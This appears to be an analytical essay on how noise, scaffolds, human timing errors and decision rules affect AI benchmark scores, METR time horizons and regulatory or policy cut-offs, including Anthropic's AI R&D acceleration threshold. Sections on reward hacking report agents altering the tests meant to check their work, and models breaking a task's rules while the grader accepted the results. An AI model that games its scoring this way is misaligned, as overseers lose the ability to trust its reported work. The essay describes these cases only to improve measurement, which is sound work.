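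These errors don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest listed times. Those times are long partly because the tasks are long and partly because someone overestimated them. As a group, the tasks are probably shorter than listed, so a model that completes them gets too much credit.

Barry estimated the size of this effect in two ways. The simpler was to cap every task at 8 hours, which reduced recent models' 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent. The other, called SIMEX, adds extra random errors to the human times and measures how much the horizons grow. Barry created 200 altered datasets for each level of added error, then extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon without any error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this suggests a reduction of 25 to 40 percent with METR's standard curve.

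The extrapolation is sensitive to errors in the data. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes rose by 150 percent. The best reason to take the adjustment seriously is that it brought the different curves closer together. After the adjustment, the model's horizon was between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes under four methods.

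In November 2026, ErnestScribbler found a different error, in the opposite direction. METR averages human completion times from successful attempts only. People who would have needed much longer may give up or run out of time, in which case the average describes the faster workers. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and including the uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals 14 percent wider.

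METR believes its times are probably too long for an expert in the usual sense, because the people it hires are skilled but have never seen the project before. It compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor. A professional who already knew the code would be faster. Whether a task counts as a two-hour task therefore depends on which kind of worker the rule uses as its standard, and no statistical adjustment can settle that.

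### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by letting the data determine how difficulty rises with length. Their simpler model is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

Here α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. Both f and β are the same for every AI. In METR's version f is a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve that never slopes downwards. Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarities between tasks in the same family.

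The curve is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks that take a person 20 minutes were barely harder for the AI models than tasks that take 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A small error in a model's measured ability changes the logarithm of its horizon by roughly the error divided by the product of β and the slope of f. Where f is nearly flat, that product is close to zero, so a small error changes the horizon a lot. If difficulty rose at a tenth of its usual rate, an error that would normally lengthen a horizon by 10 percent would multiply it by 2.6 (1.1¹⁰). A cut-off at 10 minutes would put two almost equally capable models on opposite sides, and repeating the test could easily reverse their positions.

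The leading models of 2026 have 50 percent horizons far above this range, but their horizons at higher success rates can fall inside it. With the slope used in the first example, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours has an 80 percent horizon of about 12 minutes.

The evidence for the flat stretch is fairly strong. Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, predicted the results in each group from the other four, and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both of their models did better on average than a straight line on all 12 scores, and much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Barry had earlier tried flexible curves and found they did no better than a straight line, but that analysis fitted a separate curve to each AI, which left much less data for each curve.

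Some of the new horizons fall outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. This can happen because the bootstrap measures how much a result depends on which tasks were chosen, but assumes the curve has the right shape. If that shape is wrong, collecting more tasks of the same kind would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimates of ability, α, were almost identical to METR's published horizons once rescaled. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of relative ability even where its hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect a straight line beyond 30 hours, so longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches.

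*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a harsher criticism of the 80 percent horizons, arguing that they are off by an order of magnitude. Part of the dispute is about definitions. Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so an agent may complete a typical one-hour task 95 percent of the time but average much less across all one-hour tasks, because a few are very hard for it. Barry's alternative curves, which all estimate the average across tasks, changed the 80 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by only a factor of 2. A tenfold error would therefore probably require defining the horizon differently.

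### When the agent games the scoring

METR calls it reward hacking when an agent exploits the scoring program, for instance by altering the test meant to check its work. According to METR's methods page, language models and keyword searches flag some suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Reviewers finish any rescoring before METR fits the curve.

How testers count these runs can change the score a good deal. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at a task, succeeds honestly in three, fails in one and games the scoring in two. Its success rate is 83 percent if the gamed runs count as passes, 75 percent if the tester discards them, and 50 percent if they count as failures. Counting them as passes credits the agent with work it didn't do, but treating them as failures may be too strict, since the agent might have completed the task honestly if cheating had been impossible.

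METR's methods page doesn't give horizons before and after rescoring, but the formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that counting gamed runs as passes raised the odds of success by half on every task for the earlier agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. Its success rate on 12-hour tasks would rise from 50 to 60 percent, and its horizon would rise to almost 24 hours. With a shallower slope, the same change in scoring would raise the horizon even more.

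A few long tasks can shift a time horizon by hours. Most of the gap between 12 hours and 7 for Claude Opus 4.6 came from RE-Bench results on open-ended optimisation tasks, where a clever shortcut and a cheat can look alike. Barry thought the high scores seemed legitimate. If reviewers had disagreed and counted those runs as failures, the published horizon would probably have fallen by at least as much as it did when Barry removed the tasks.

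### How fast do horizons grow?

Most people know METR's work from its chart of horizons against release dates, which shows horizons growing exponentially. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of the longest horizons at about 210 days over the whole period since 2019, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The latest figure, from November 2026, is about 3.6 months (110 days). At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the 210-day rate.

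Most of the errors described above have little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, though those variations changed individual horizons substantially. If all the human times are too long by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and the doubling time stays the same.

An error of that size matters little for forecasting AI progress. It corresponds to about 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by only four or five months. It matters more to a regulator who has to classify one model today, because a 2.3-fold error could make a 5-hour horizon look like more than 11 hours.

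The doubling time could still be biased. METR may have assigned its harder tasks to stronger programmers, who would finish them faster than average. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are relative to the short ones, and METR would be underestimating how fast time horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

Extrapolating the trend is riskier than measuring it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of trend to the data from the 228-task suite. All four described past models about equally well, but their predictions for future models differed widely. In response to questions about other trends, METR says that an exponential fitted its 2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. That is a good reason to describe past growth as exponential,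 but it doesn't help much in choosing between an exponential and a slightly accelerating curve, because the two would look alike until the horizons became very long.

### METR's update of November 2026

In March, Cotra doubted that her colleagues could write similar tasks fast enough to keep up with the models. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results that include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The doubling time of 3.6 months comes from the same report.

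A work week is about 40 hours, which is more than three times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 but well inside that model's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With an interval this wide, the old suite could establish little about the length of task its best models could handle. This doesn't imply that the two models are equally capable, since there is plenty of other evidence of progress between them.

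The two estimates also rest on different tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January, models' horizons changed, and METR attributed most of the change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Comparisons between a horizon from November and one from February are probably affected in a similar way. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people, the part of the earlier method that Barry trusted least. "About a work week" is a rounded figure, and nothing in the earlier analyses suggests that METR could measure a horizon this long to within a factor of two.

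Hours may also become a less useful unit as tasks get longer. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people can't trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Cotra points out that few month-long projects meet this standard, because a team can usually divide them into smaller jobs. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of almost any size, if other agents can divide the work and keep good records. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take, which would change every long horizon even if the models stayed the same.

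Models did much worse on the new tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's researchers, who scored them, considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied agent benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

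Critics had long objected that METR's tasks are too tidy to represent real work. The day after the update, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons at an 80 percent success rate with data OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, these horizons were converted into METR's units from models' scores on another index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

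Even so, METR would agree with much of the criticism. It warns on its methods page that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, which is more than any confidence interval for one suite of tasks covers.

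## How do these swings compare with the cut-offs?

On a benchmark of 500 tasks, repeating the test is unlikely to change a model's classification unless its average score is within about 2 percentage points of the cut-off. A different scaffold or hosting company can move a model's score across a cut-off 20 points away. The table gives the size of each effect.

| What changes | Size of the change | Test |
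|---|---|---|
| Nothing (identical runs) | Standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points | SWE-bench Verified |
| Nothing, on a smaller benchmark | Standard deviation of up to 4.5 points | Terminal-Bench |
| Selection of tasks | Standard error of about 1.5 points for 500 tasks, 5 for 50 | Calculated from SWE-bench Verified results |
| Temperature | 0 to 15 points | SWE-bench Verified |
| Wording of the prompt | Standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.9 points | Three question-answering tests |
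| Advice to search for information | 8 points | BeyondSWE |
| Scaffold | 1 to 44 points | Three programming and research benchmarks |
| Memory and processing power | 1.5 to 6 points | SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Time limit | Most of a 20-point gap between scaffolds | Terminal-Bench |
| Tools | 1 to 19 points for one tool, over 50 for two that do the same job | AutoformBench |
| Hosting company | About 40 points | GPQA-Diamond |
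| Token budget | 0.3 to 12 points, or a time horizon seven times as long | Five benchmarks, and AISI's cybersecurity tasks |
| Counting any success in five attempts | Up to 25 points | SWE-bench Verified |
| Selection of tasks for a time horizon | A factor of about 2 in either direction | METR's suite |
| Analysis of the same attempts | 5 to 12 hours for one model | METR's suite |

The largest swings come from particular models and are not typical. Whether a swing matters for a legal duty depends on how close the model is to the cut-off and whether more runs would remove the error.

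### An agent just below the line

A law might place a duty on any model that solves at least 35 percent of SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4 percent in the R2E-Gym scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. That average is 0.6 points below the cut-off, or three tasks out of 500, so the duty should not apply.

The cut-off is 0.4 standard deviations above the average (0.6 ÷ 1.5), and about 34 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Relying on a single run would therefore lead to a wrong designation about a third of the time. If the tester did three runs and one crossing were enough, the chance of a wrong designation would be about 72 percent (1 − 0.655³). The average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.47 points and would cross the cut-off about 10 percent of the time.

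These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues checked this for their 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, and 11 passed, although a check on only ten runs can miss moderate departures from the curve. DeepSWE-preview's ten scores in R2E-Gym ranged from 31.6 to 37.0 percent, so at least one real run would have crossed this cut-off.

The wording of the law also affects how often a model would meet the cut-off. "At least 35 percent" means 175 tasks, and "more than 35 percent" means 176. With a correction for counting in whole tasks, a single run would meet the cut-off about 37 percent of the time under the first wording and 32 percent under the second.

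The risk falls quickly as the model's average score moves away from the cut-off. The next table shows this for the same standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Average below the cut-off by | One run crosses | At least one of three runs crosses | Ten-run average crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 34% | 72% | 10% |
| 1 point | 25% | 58% | 2% |
| 2 points | 9% | 25% | Under 0.01% |
| 3 points | 2% | 7% | Under 0.01% |

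The same figures apply in reverse to a model that averages 2 points above the cut-off. It would escape the duty 9 percent of the time if tested once, and 25 percent of the time if its developer could test it three times and report the lowest score.

Most models won't be this close to the cut-off. If models' true averages were spread evenly across a 40-point range around it, classifying each model from one run would get about 3 percent of them wrong, and using the average of ten runs would get about 1 percent wrong. To get the 3 percent, we add up the chance of an error over every possible distance from the cut-off and divide by 40. The sum is 0.8 times the standard deviation (2 ÷ √(2π)), or 1.2 points here. A scaffold that lowered every score by 7.5 points, the difference it made to Qwen3-32B, would change the classification of 19 percent of the models.

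### One model on both sides of 50 percent

If the cut-off were 50 percent, a regulator's decision about Devstral-2 would depend on whether the model was tested in nano-agent or R2E-Gym. Its ten runs in nano-agent all scored above the cut-off, from 61.8 to 65.0 percent, while its ten runs in R2E-Gym all scored below it, from 32.2 to 37.0 percent.

The two averages are about 12 and 10 standard deviations from the cut-off, so further runs would not change either result. A tester who used only one of the scaffolds would see ten consistent scores and have good reason to trust the result. Any cut-off between 37.0 and 61.8 percent would produce the same disagreement.

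The earlier example also depends on the scaffold. DeepSWE-preview's best run in nano-agent scored 32.4 percent, so a regulator who used that scaffold would almost never designate the model under a 35 percent cut-off. In R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 averaged 34.9 percent and would cross that cut-off in about 47 percent of single runs. The status of both models in R2E-Gym would depend largely on chance, even though Devstral-2 solves twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent.

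If a law counted a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeded, Devstral-2 would score above 50 percent in both scaffolds, at least at temperature 0, but the law would also cover DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym.

### Thirteen months inside one interval

For time horizons, the error is easier to compare with the pace of progress. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is about 12.5 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so the interval spans about 13 months of progress, 4 below the estimate and 9 above it.

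At METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every seven months, the same interval would span about 25 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 update, predicted that the recent faster growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown.

Even an interval this wide is enough to place the model above a 2-hour cut-off and below a 100-hour one. But it contains 8 hours, the upper end of the range in Anthropic's old checkpoint for software engineering. Of the seven analyses of Claude Opus 4.6's results described in the previous section, three give a horizon above 8 hours and four give one below. All seven use the same attempts by the same model, so a regulator would have to choose an analysis as well as a cut-off.

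### Four models just short of 50 percent

Models have come close to a published cut-off. Anthropic's criterion was an average pass rate above 50 percent over ten runs on the hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which would probably take an engineer more than an hour each. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives the scores of three models, and the card for Claude Opus 4.5 adds a fourth.

| Model | Average tasks solved | Pass rate | Distance below the cut-off |
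|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | 4.4 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% | 2.6 tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3% | 2.1 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | 1.5 tasks |

The cards give no standard deviation for these scores, but other results allow a rough estimate. If run-to-run variation accounts for half of the total variance, as it did for DeepSWE-preview, one run on 45 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, or 2.4 tasks. Averaging ten runs would reduce that to about 1.7 points.

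On this assumption, a single run of Claude Opus 4.5 would have crossed the cut-off about one time in four, and a ten-run average about one time in fifty. But on another set of 45 tasks of the same kind, the model would have scored above 50 percent about one time in four, however many runs Anthropic did.

Anthropic also changed the task list, using 42 tasks for the first two models and 45 for the others. If the 45 include the original 42, Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored between 43 and exactly 50 percent on the old list, depending on how it did on the three new tasks. Even at the top of that range, its score would not have been above 50 percent.

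None of this had much practical effect. By the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic believed its models were "arguably" at the checkpoint, and it had already adopted the accompanying security measures. Anthropic was still running the hard tasks in 2026, when it listed them in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Claude Opus 4.5 came even closer to another cut-off. On its private set of AI research tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 0.6 as strong evidence that a model could not do the job of an entry-level researcher, and a higher score as a reason for closer scrutiny. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. After closer scrutiny, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.5 did not meet the entry-level researcher threshold, partly because none of the 18 staff it surveyed thought it did.

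The survey had its own cut-off. The median estimate of the model's boost to productivity had to be below threefold to rule the threshold out. The median improvement was 100 percent (twofold), but the mean was 220 percent (3.2-fold), so a rule based on the mean would not have ruled the threshold out.

A similar choice arose in several of the automated tests. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained a simulated four-legged robot, one run crossed the threshold but the median was well below it. On a task to build a scaffold for a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.5's best score was 0.975, above the threshold of 0.9, but its mean was below it. Both are real cases like the three-run example, where one crossing is much easier to get than a high average.

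Elicitation sometimes made scores misleadingly high. In one task, models had to speed up a program, and Anthropic's scaffold repeatedly encouraged them to consider whether they could do more. This often led recent models to break the task's rules, and the scoring program accepted the results. Anthropic stopped treating two versions of the task as reliable.

As models reach more of these cut-offs, classifying them depends more on judgement. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with how Anthropic classified that model but argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to get the next major model right. That is one commentator's opinion, but the Claude Opus 4.5 card also acknowledges that earlier decisions had relied on automated tests and that the decision on Opus 4.5 could not.

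### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had met a much more important threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives two ways to meet it. The first requires a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second requires AI to help double the pace of progress relative to the baseline.

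If the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to increase monitoring by recording critical development work, using AI to look for security threats from both staff and AI systems, and systematically assessing its models' alignment.

The evidence had been close to the cut-off for months. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure described as plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

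METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, and also says that those models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They took no payment from Anthropic, but the company could redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

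According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one line to the scores from before October 2025 and another to those after it. The second line rises 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

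That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. The assumption about difficulty matters because an index of this kind has no natural unit, so an assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent gains look larger. METR's alternative assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

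| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's system card for an earlier Haiku model | About 1.7 |

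The last figure comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which attributes the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 to the inclusion of more unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks a reader using only public models could argue for one sudden jump at the first Mythos model and no lasting change in pace. dprkay refitted METR's graph with a separate jump at that point and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026).

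METR sees at least two possible explanations for the 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that Anthropic does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, an amendment to Anthropic's investor prospectus said the company had determined that the threshold had been met. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

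As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the pace of research. But this difference means nobody can check the finding by testing Claude Mythos 5.2 again. Part of the evidence is a forecast, and METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing forecasts for future models.

### Did METR measure what the threshold describes?

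METR's factor of about two and the policy's factor of two look directly comparable, but they differ in several ways.

| | METR's estimate | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | The pace expected without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended pace observed without it |
| Kind of progress | Well-specified tasks | Overall capabilities |
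| Timing | Progress up to October 2026 | Progress that Anthropic observes or expects |
| Cause | Any, with a separate estimate of AI's share | AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part |
| Outlook | Not part of the estimate | Continuing the trend likely to bring greater acceleration |

A different baseline could easily change the answer. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been relatively slow, which would make the later increase look larger. If the company's fastest extended pace without AI was 20 percent above METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would become about 1.6. The earlier version of the policy used another baseline, the average pace from 2018 to 2024.

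METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. The policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the acceleration, so a guess of 80 percent would satisfy it even if the true share were considerably lower.

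Another explanation would weaken that case. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling could be a later effect of the same kind of large-scale reasoning training.

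The public data can't rule this out, because both explanations predict a steeper line after late 2025. METR's reasons for attributing most of the change to AI are redacted, so readers have to rely on its judgement. Over a longer period, a one-off gain from a new training method should leave the line straight, while AI that keeps speeding up research should make it curve upwards.

Productivity surveys can't settle the matter either, as the policy states. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model to explain why. Progress depends on training compute as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour must be boosted by the square of the speed-up in methods, or a factor of about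 four to nine.

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised the company's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions.

Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of an estimate of about two, but so is the opposite, since the public estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The stronger argument for Anthropic's finding is that the policy counts expected progress, and a company that measures 1.9 and expects the pace to keep rising can expect to pass 2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next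 year.

### Does fast progress make the noise harmless?

A regulator might not worry much about any of these errors if models improve quickly. When horizons double every 3.6 months, a model whose measured horizon is half its true one will soon have a successor that scores above the cut-off even with the same error. The regulator would be a few months late, which may be acceptable in exchange for a simple rule.

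Faster progress also leaves fewer models near the cut-off. The expected number of releases scored on the wrong side is about 0.8 times the standard deviation divided by the typical gain per release. On Anthropic's hard programming tasks, the four models gained an average of 2.4 points per release. At the estimated standard deviation of 1.7 points for a ten-run average, a developer would expect about 0.6 misclassified releases as its models passed the cut-off, or nearly two with single runs. If each release gained 10 points, those numbers would fall to about 0.1 and 0.4.

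This argument works for random error but much less well for a poor setup. A tester who keeps using the same weak scaffold will underestimate the successor too. Devstral-2 was 15 points below the imaginary 50 percent cut-off in R2E-Gym. At 2.4 points per release, its successors would need six or seven releases to cross, even though Devstral-2 was already well above it in nano-agent.

Another problem with the argument is that a missed model still matters after a better one appears. Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to a particular model, so designating the successor doesn't provide the missing risk assessment of the earlier model, which customers may still be using. If the developer has published the earlier model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies.

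Delay matters less when a duty applies to a company's work as a whole. Anthropic's research threshold is closer to this kind, because a late finding postpones the extra monitoring but doesn't permanently exempt a product from it. Even so, if the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, as METR considers plausible, the finding of 10 November came 118 days late, which is slightly longer than the current doubling time of horizons.

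Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Zinner argues that benchmark trends are always somewhat late because the research behind a model is finished before anyone can test it. Faster progress shortens the wait for a clear result, but more happens during the wait, including work on the next model.

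## What should a designation rest on?

The same test results can put a model in a regulated class under one decision rule and keep it out under another, so a law needs to specify the rule as well as the cut-off. Several measures could replace an agentic score. Training compute and pretraining loss vary much less, but neither reflects large gains in ability that agentic scores can show. Pooled indices and expert judgement reflect more of those gains without giving a precise cut-off.

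### Which quantity does the rule mean?

A 50 percent cut-off could apply to a model's typical score in a stated setup, with a named scaffold, tools, token budget and time limit. It could also apply to the best score that reasonable effort can get from the model in any setup.

Testers can measure typical performance more precisely by doing more runs, because every run in the stated setup is a direct sample of it. They can only put a lower limit on best performance, since nobody can try every setup.

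Typical performance suits a rule that compares models, such as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, while best performance suits a rule about misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to use the tester's scaffold. The EU's code of practice leans towards best performance when it tells developers to match what malicious users could achieve, but the AI Act itself doesn't specify which to use. If a law doesn't specify, a developer can defend a score from a modest setup and a regulator a higher score from a better one, and both can be accurate.

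### Four rules, one set of scores

Suppose a legal duty applies once a model scores 50 percent on a benchmark of 500 tasks, and the law lists three permitted scaffolds. A tester runs a model five times with each scaffold.

| Scaffold | Scores of the five runs | Average | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46.2, 47.8, 48.4, 49.0, 50.6 | 48.4 | 46.4 to 50.4 |
| B | 50.8, 51.6, 52.4, 53.0, 54.2 | 52.4 | 50.8 to 54.0 |
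| C | 43.0, 44.2, 44.6, 45.4, 46.8 | 44.8 | 43.0 to 46.6 |

The next table applies four decision rules to these scores. All but the last use only scaffold A.

| Decision rule | Result | Does the duty apply? | Error the rule favours | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single run | 46.2 to 50.6, depending on the run | In one run out of five | Neither | 500 |
| The average of five runs | 48.4 | No | Neither | 2,500 |
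| The upper end of the interval | 50.4 | Yes | Designating a model that is really below the cut-off | 2,500 |
| The highest average over the listed scaffolds | 52.4 | Yes | Designating too often if the law means typical performance, too rarely if it means best performance | 7,500 |

At $10 per attempt, about what AISI's long cybersecurity runs cost, the total is $5,000 to $75,000, which is little for a large developer. The staff time needed to get three scaffolds working properly probably costs more.

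A single run is the easiest result to influence, because anyone who can repeat the test and choose which score to report will usually get the designation they want for a model near the threshold.

Averaging reduces this problem only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose a model's true average is exactly at the cut-off, and its developer checks the running average after each run and stops as soon as it falls below the cut-off. The developer has about a 75 percent chance of stopping within five runs (1 − 252/1,024). Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of scaffold choice, so a developer could report 44.8 by picking scaffold C, while a critic could report 52.4 by picking B.

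Using the upper end of the interval reduces the risk of missing a model by chance, but it also designates many models that belong outside the class. With five runs and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it would designate, about four times in five, a model whose true average is one point below the threshold. The developer can respond by testing more to narrow the interval. If 20 runs in scaffold A had the same average and spread, the upper end would fall from 50.4 to 49.2, and the duty would no longer apply.

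This is a good incentive because it rewards the developer for measuring precisely. A rule that required the whole interval to be above the cut-off would reward imprecise measurement. With only two runs, the interval would typically extend about 13.5 points to each side, so a model could average 63 percent and avoid designation.

If the rule referred to a broad ability, more runs would not help the developer, because the interval would then have to include task-sampling error. For 500 tasks, that error alone adds about 3 points to each side, so the upper end for scaffold A would stay above 51 however often the tester repeated the benchmark.

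None of the first three rules would correct for a weak scaffold. Using the highest average across a list of scaffolds does, as long as the list contains a good one, but it slightly overstates the score because the highest average is partly luck. If three scaffolds were equally good, the best of their five-run averages would be about 0.6 points too high, and with ten scaffolds it would be about 1 point too high. The highest single run out of 15 would be about 2.6 points too high. A tester can remove this bias by using the existing runs only to choose the scaffold, then scoring it on new runs.

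Under this rule, a developer could lobby to keep a strong scaffold off the list, or train its model for its own product and neglect the listed alternatives. Lawmakers could respond by requiring the list to include the developer's own product, and by letting the regulator add scaffolds but not letting the developer remove any. Hobbhahn and colleagues similarly suggested that an authority's result should prevail if it is substantially better than the developer's.

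The choice between the rules depends on how bad each error is. If a missed model does R times as much harm as a needless designation, a regulator who wants to minimise expected harm should designate whenever the probability that the model is above the cut-off exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + R). Comparing the average with the cut-off treats the two errors as equally bad. A regulator who uses the upper end of a 95 percent interval instead will designate a model at a probability of 2.5 percent, which implies that a missed model is 39 times as bad as a needless designation. Both figures assume that every true average was equally likely before the test. A legislator who finds 39 too high can choose a narrower interval.

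### Pooling many benchmarks

A pooled index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, depends less on any one test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula behind it:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model 2 units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88 percent on it, and a model 1 unit below should score 27 percent. A program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results together.

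Because the index pools results from several benchmarks, a poor scaffold on one of them has less effect on the score. Pooling won't help if the tester under-elicits the model on every benchmark. It also makes the score less specific. The index measures general performance, so a regulator concerned about autonomy would have to assume that autonomy rises with general performance.

Epoch AI publishes a low and a high bound for most models' scores. In a table that runs to December 2025, the leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 154.0, with bounds of 151.5 and 158.4. GPT-5.2 scores 152.0, with bounds of 149.0 and 157.0. GPT-5 scores exactly 150 and has no bounds, presumably because Epoch AI uses it to fix the scale.

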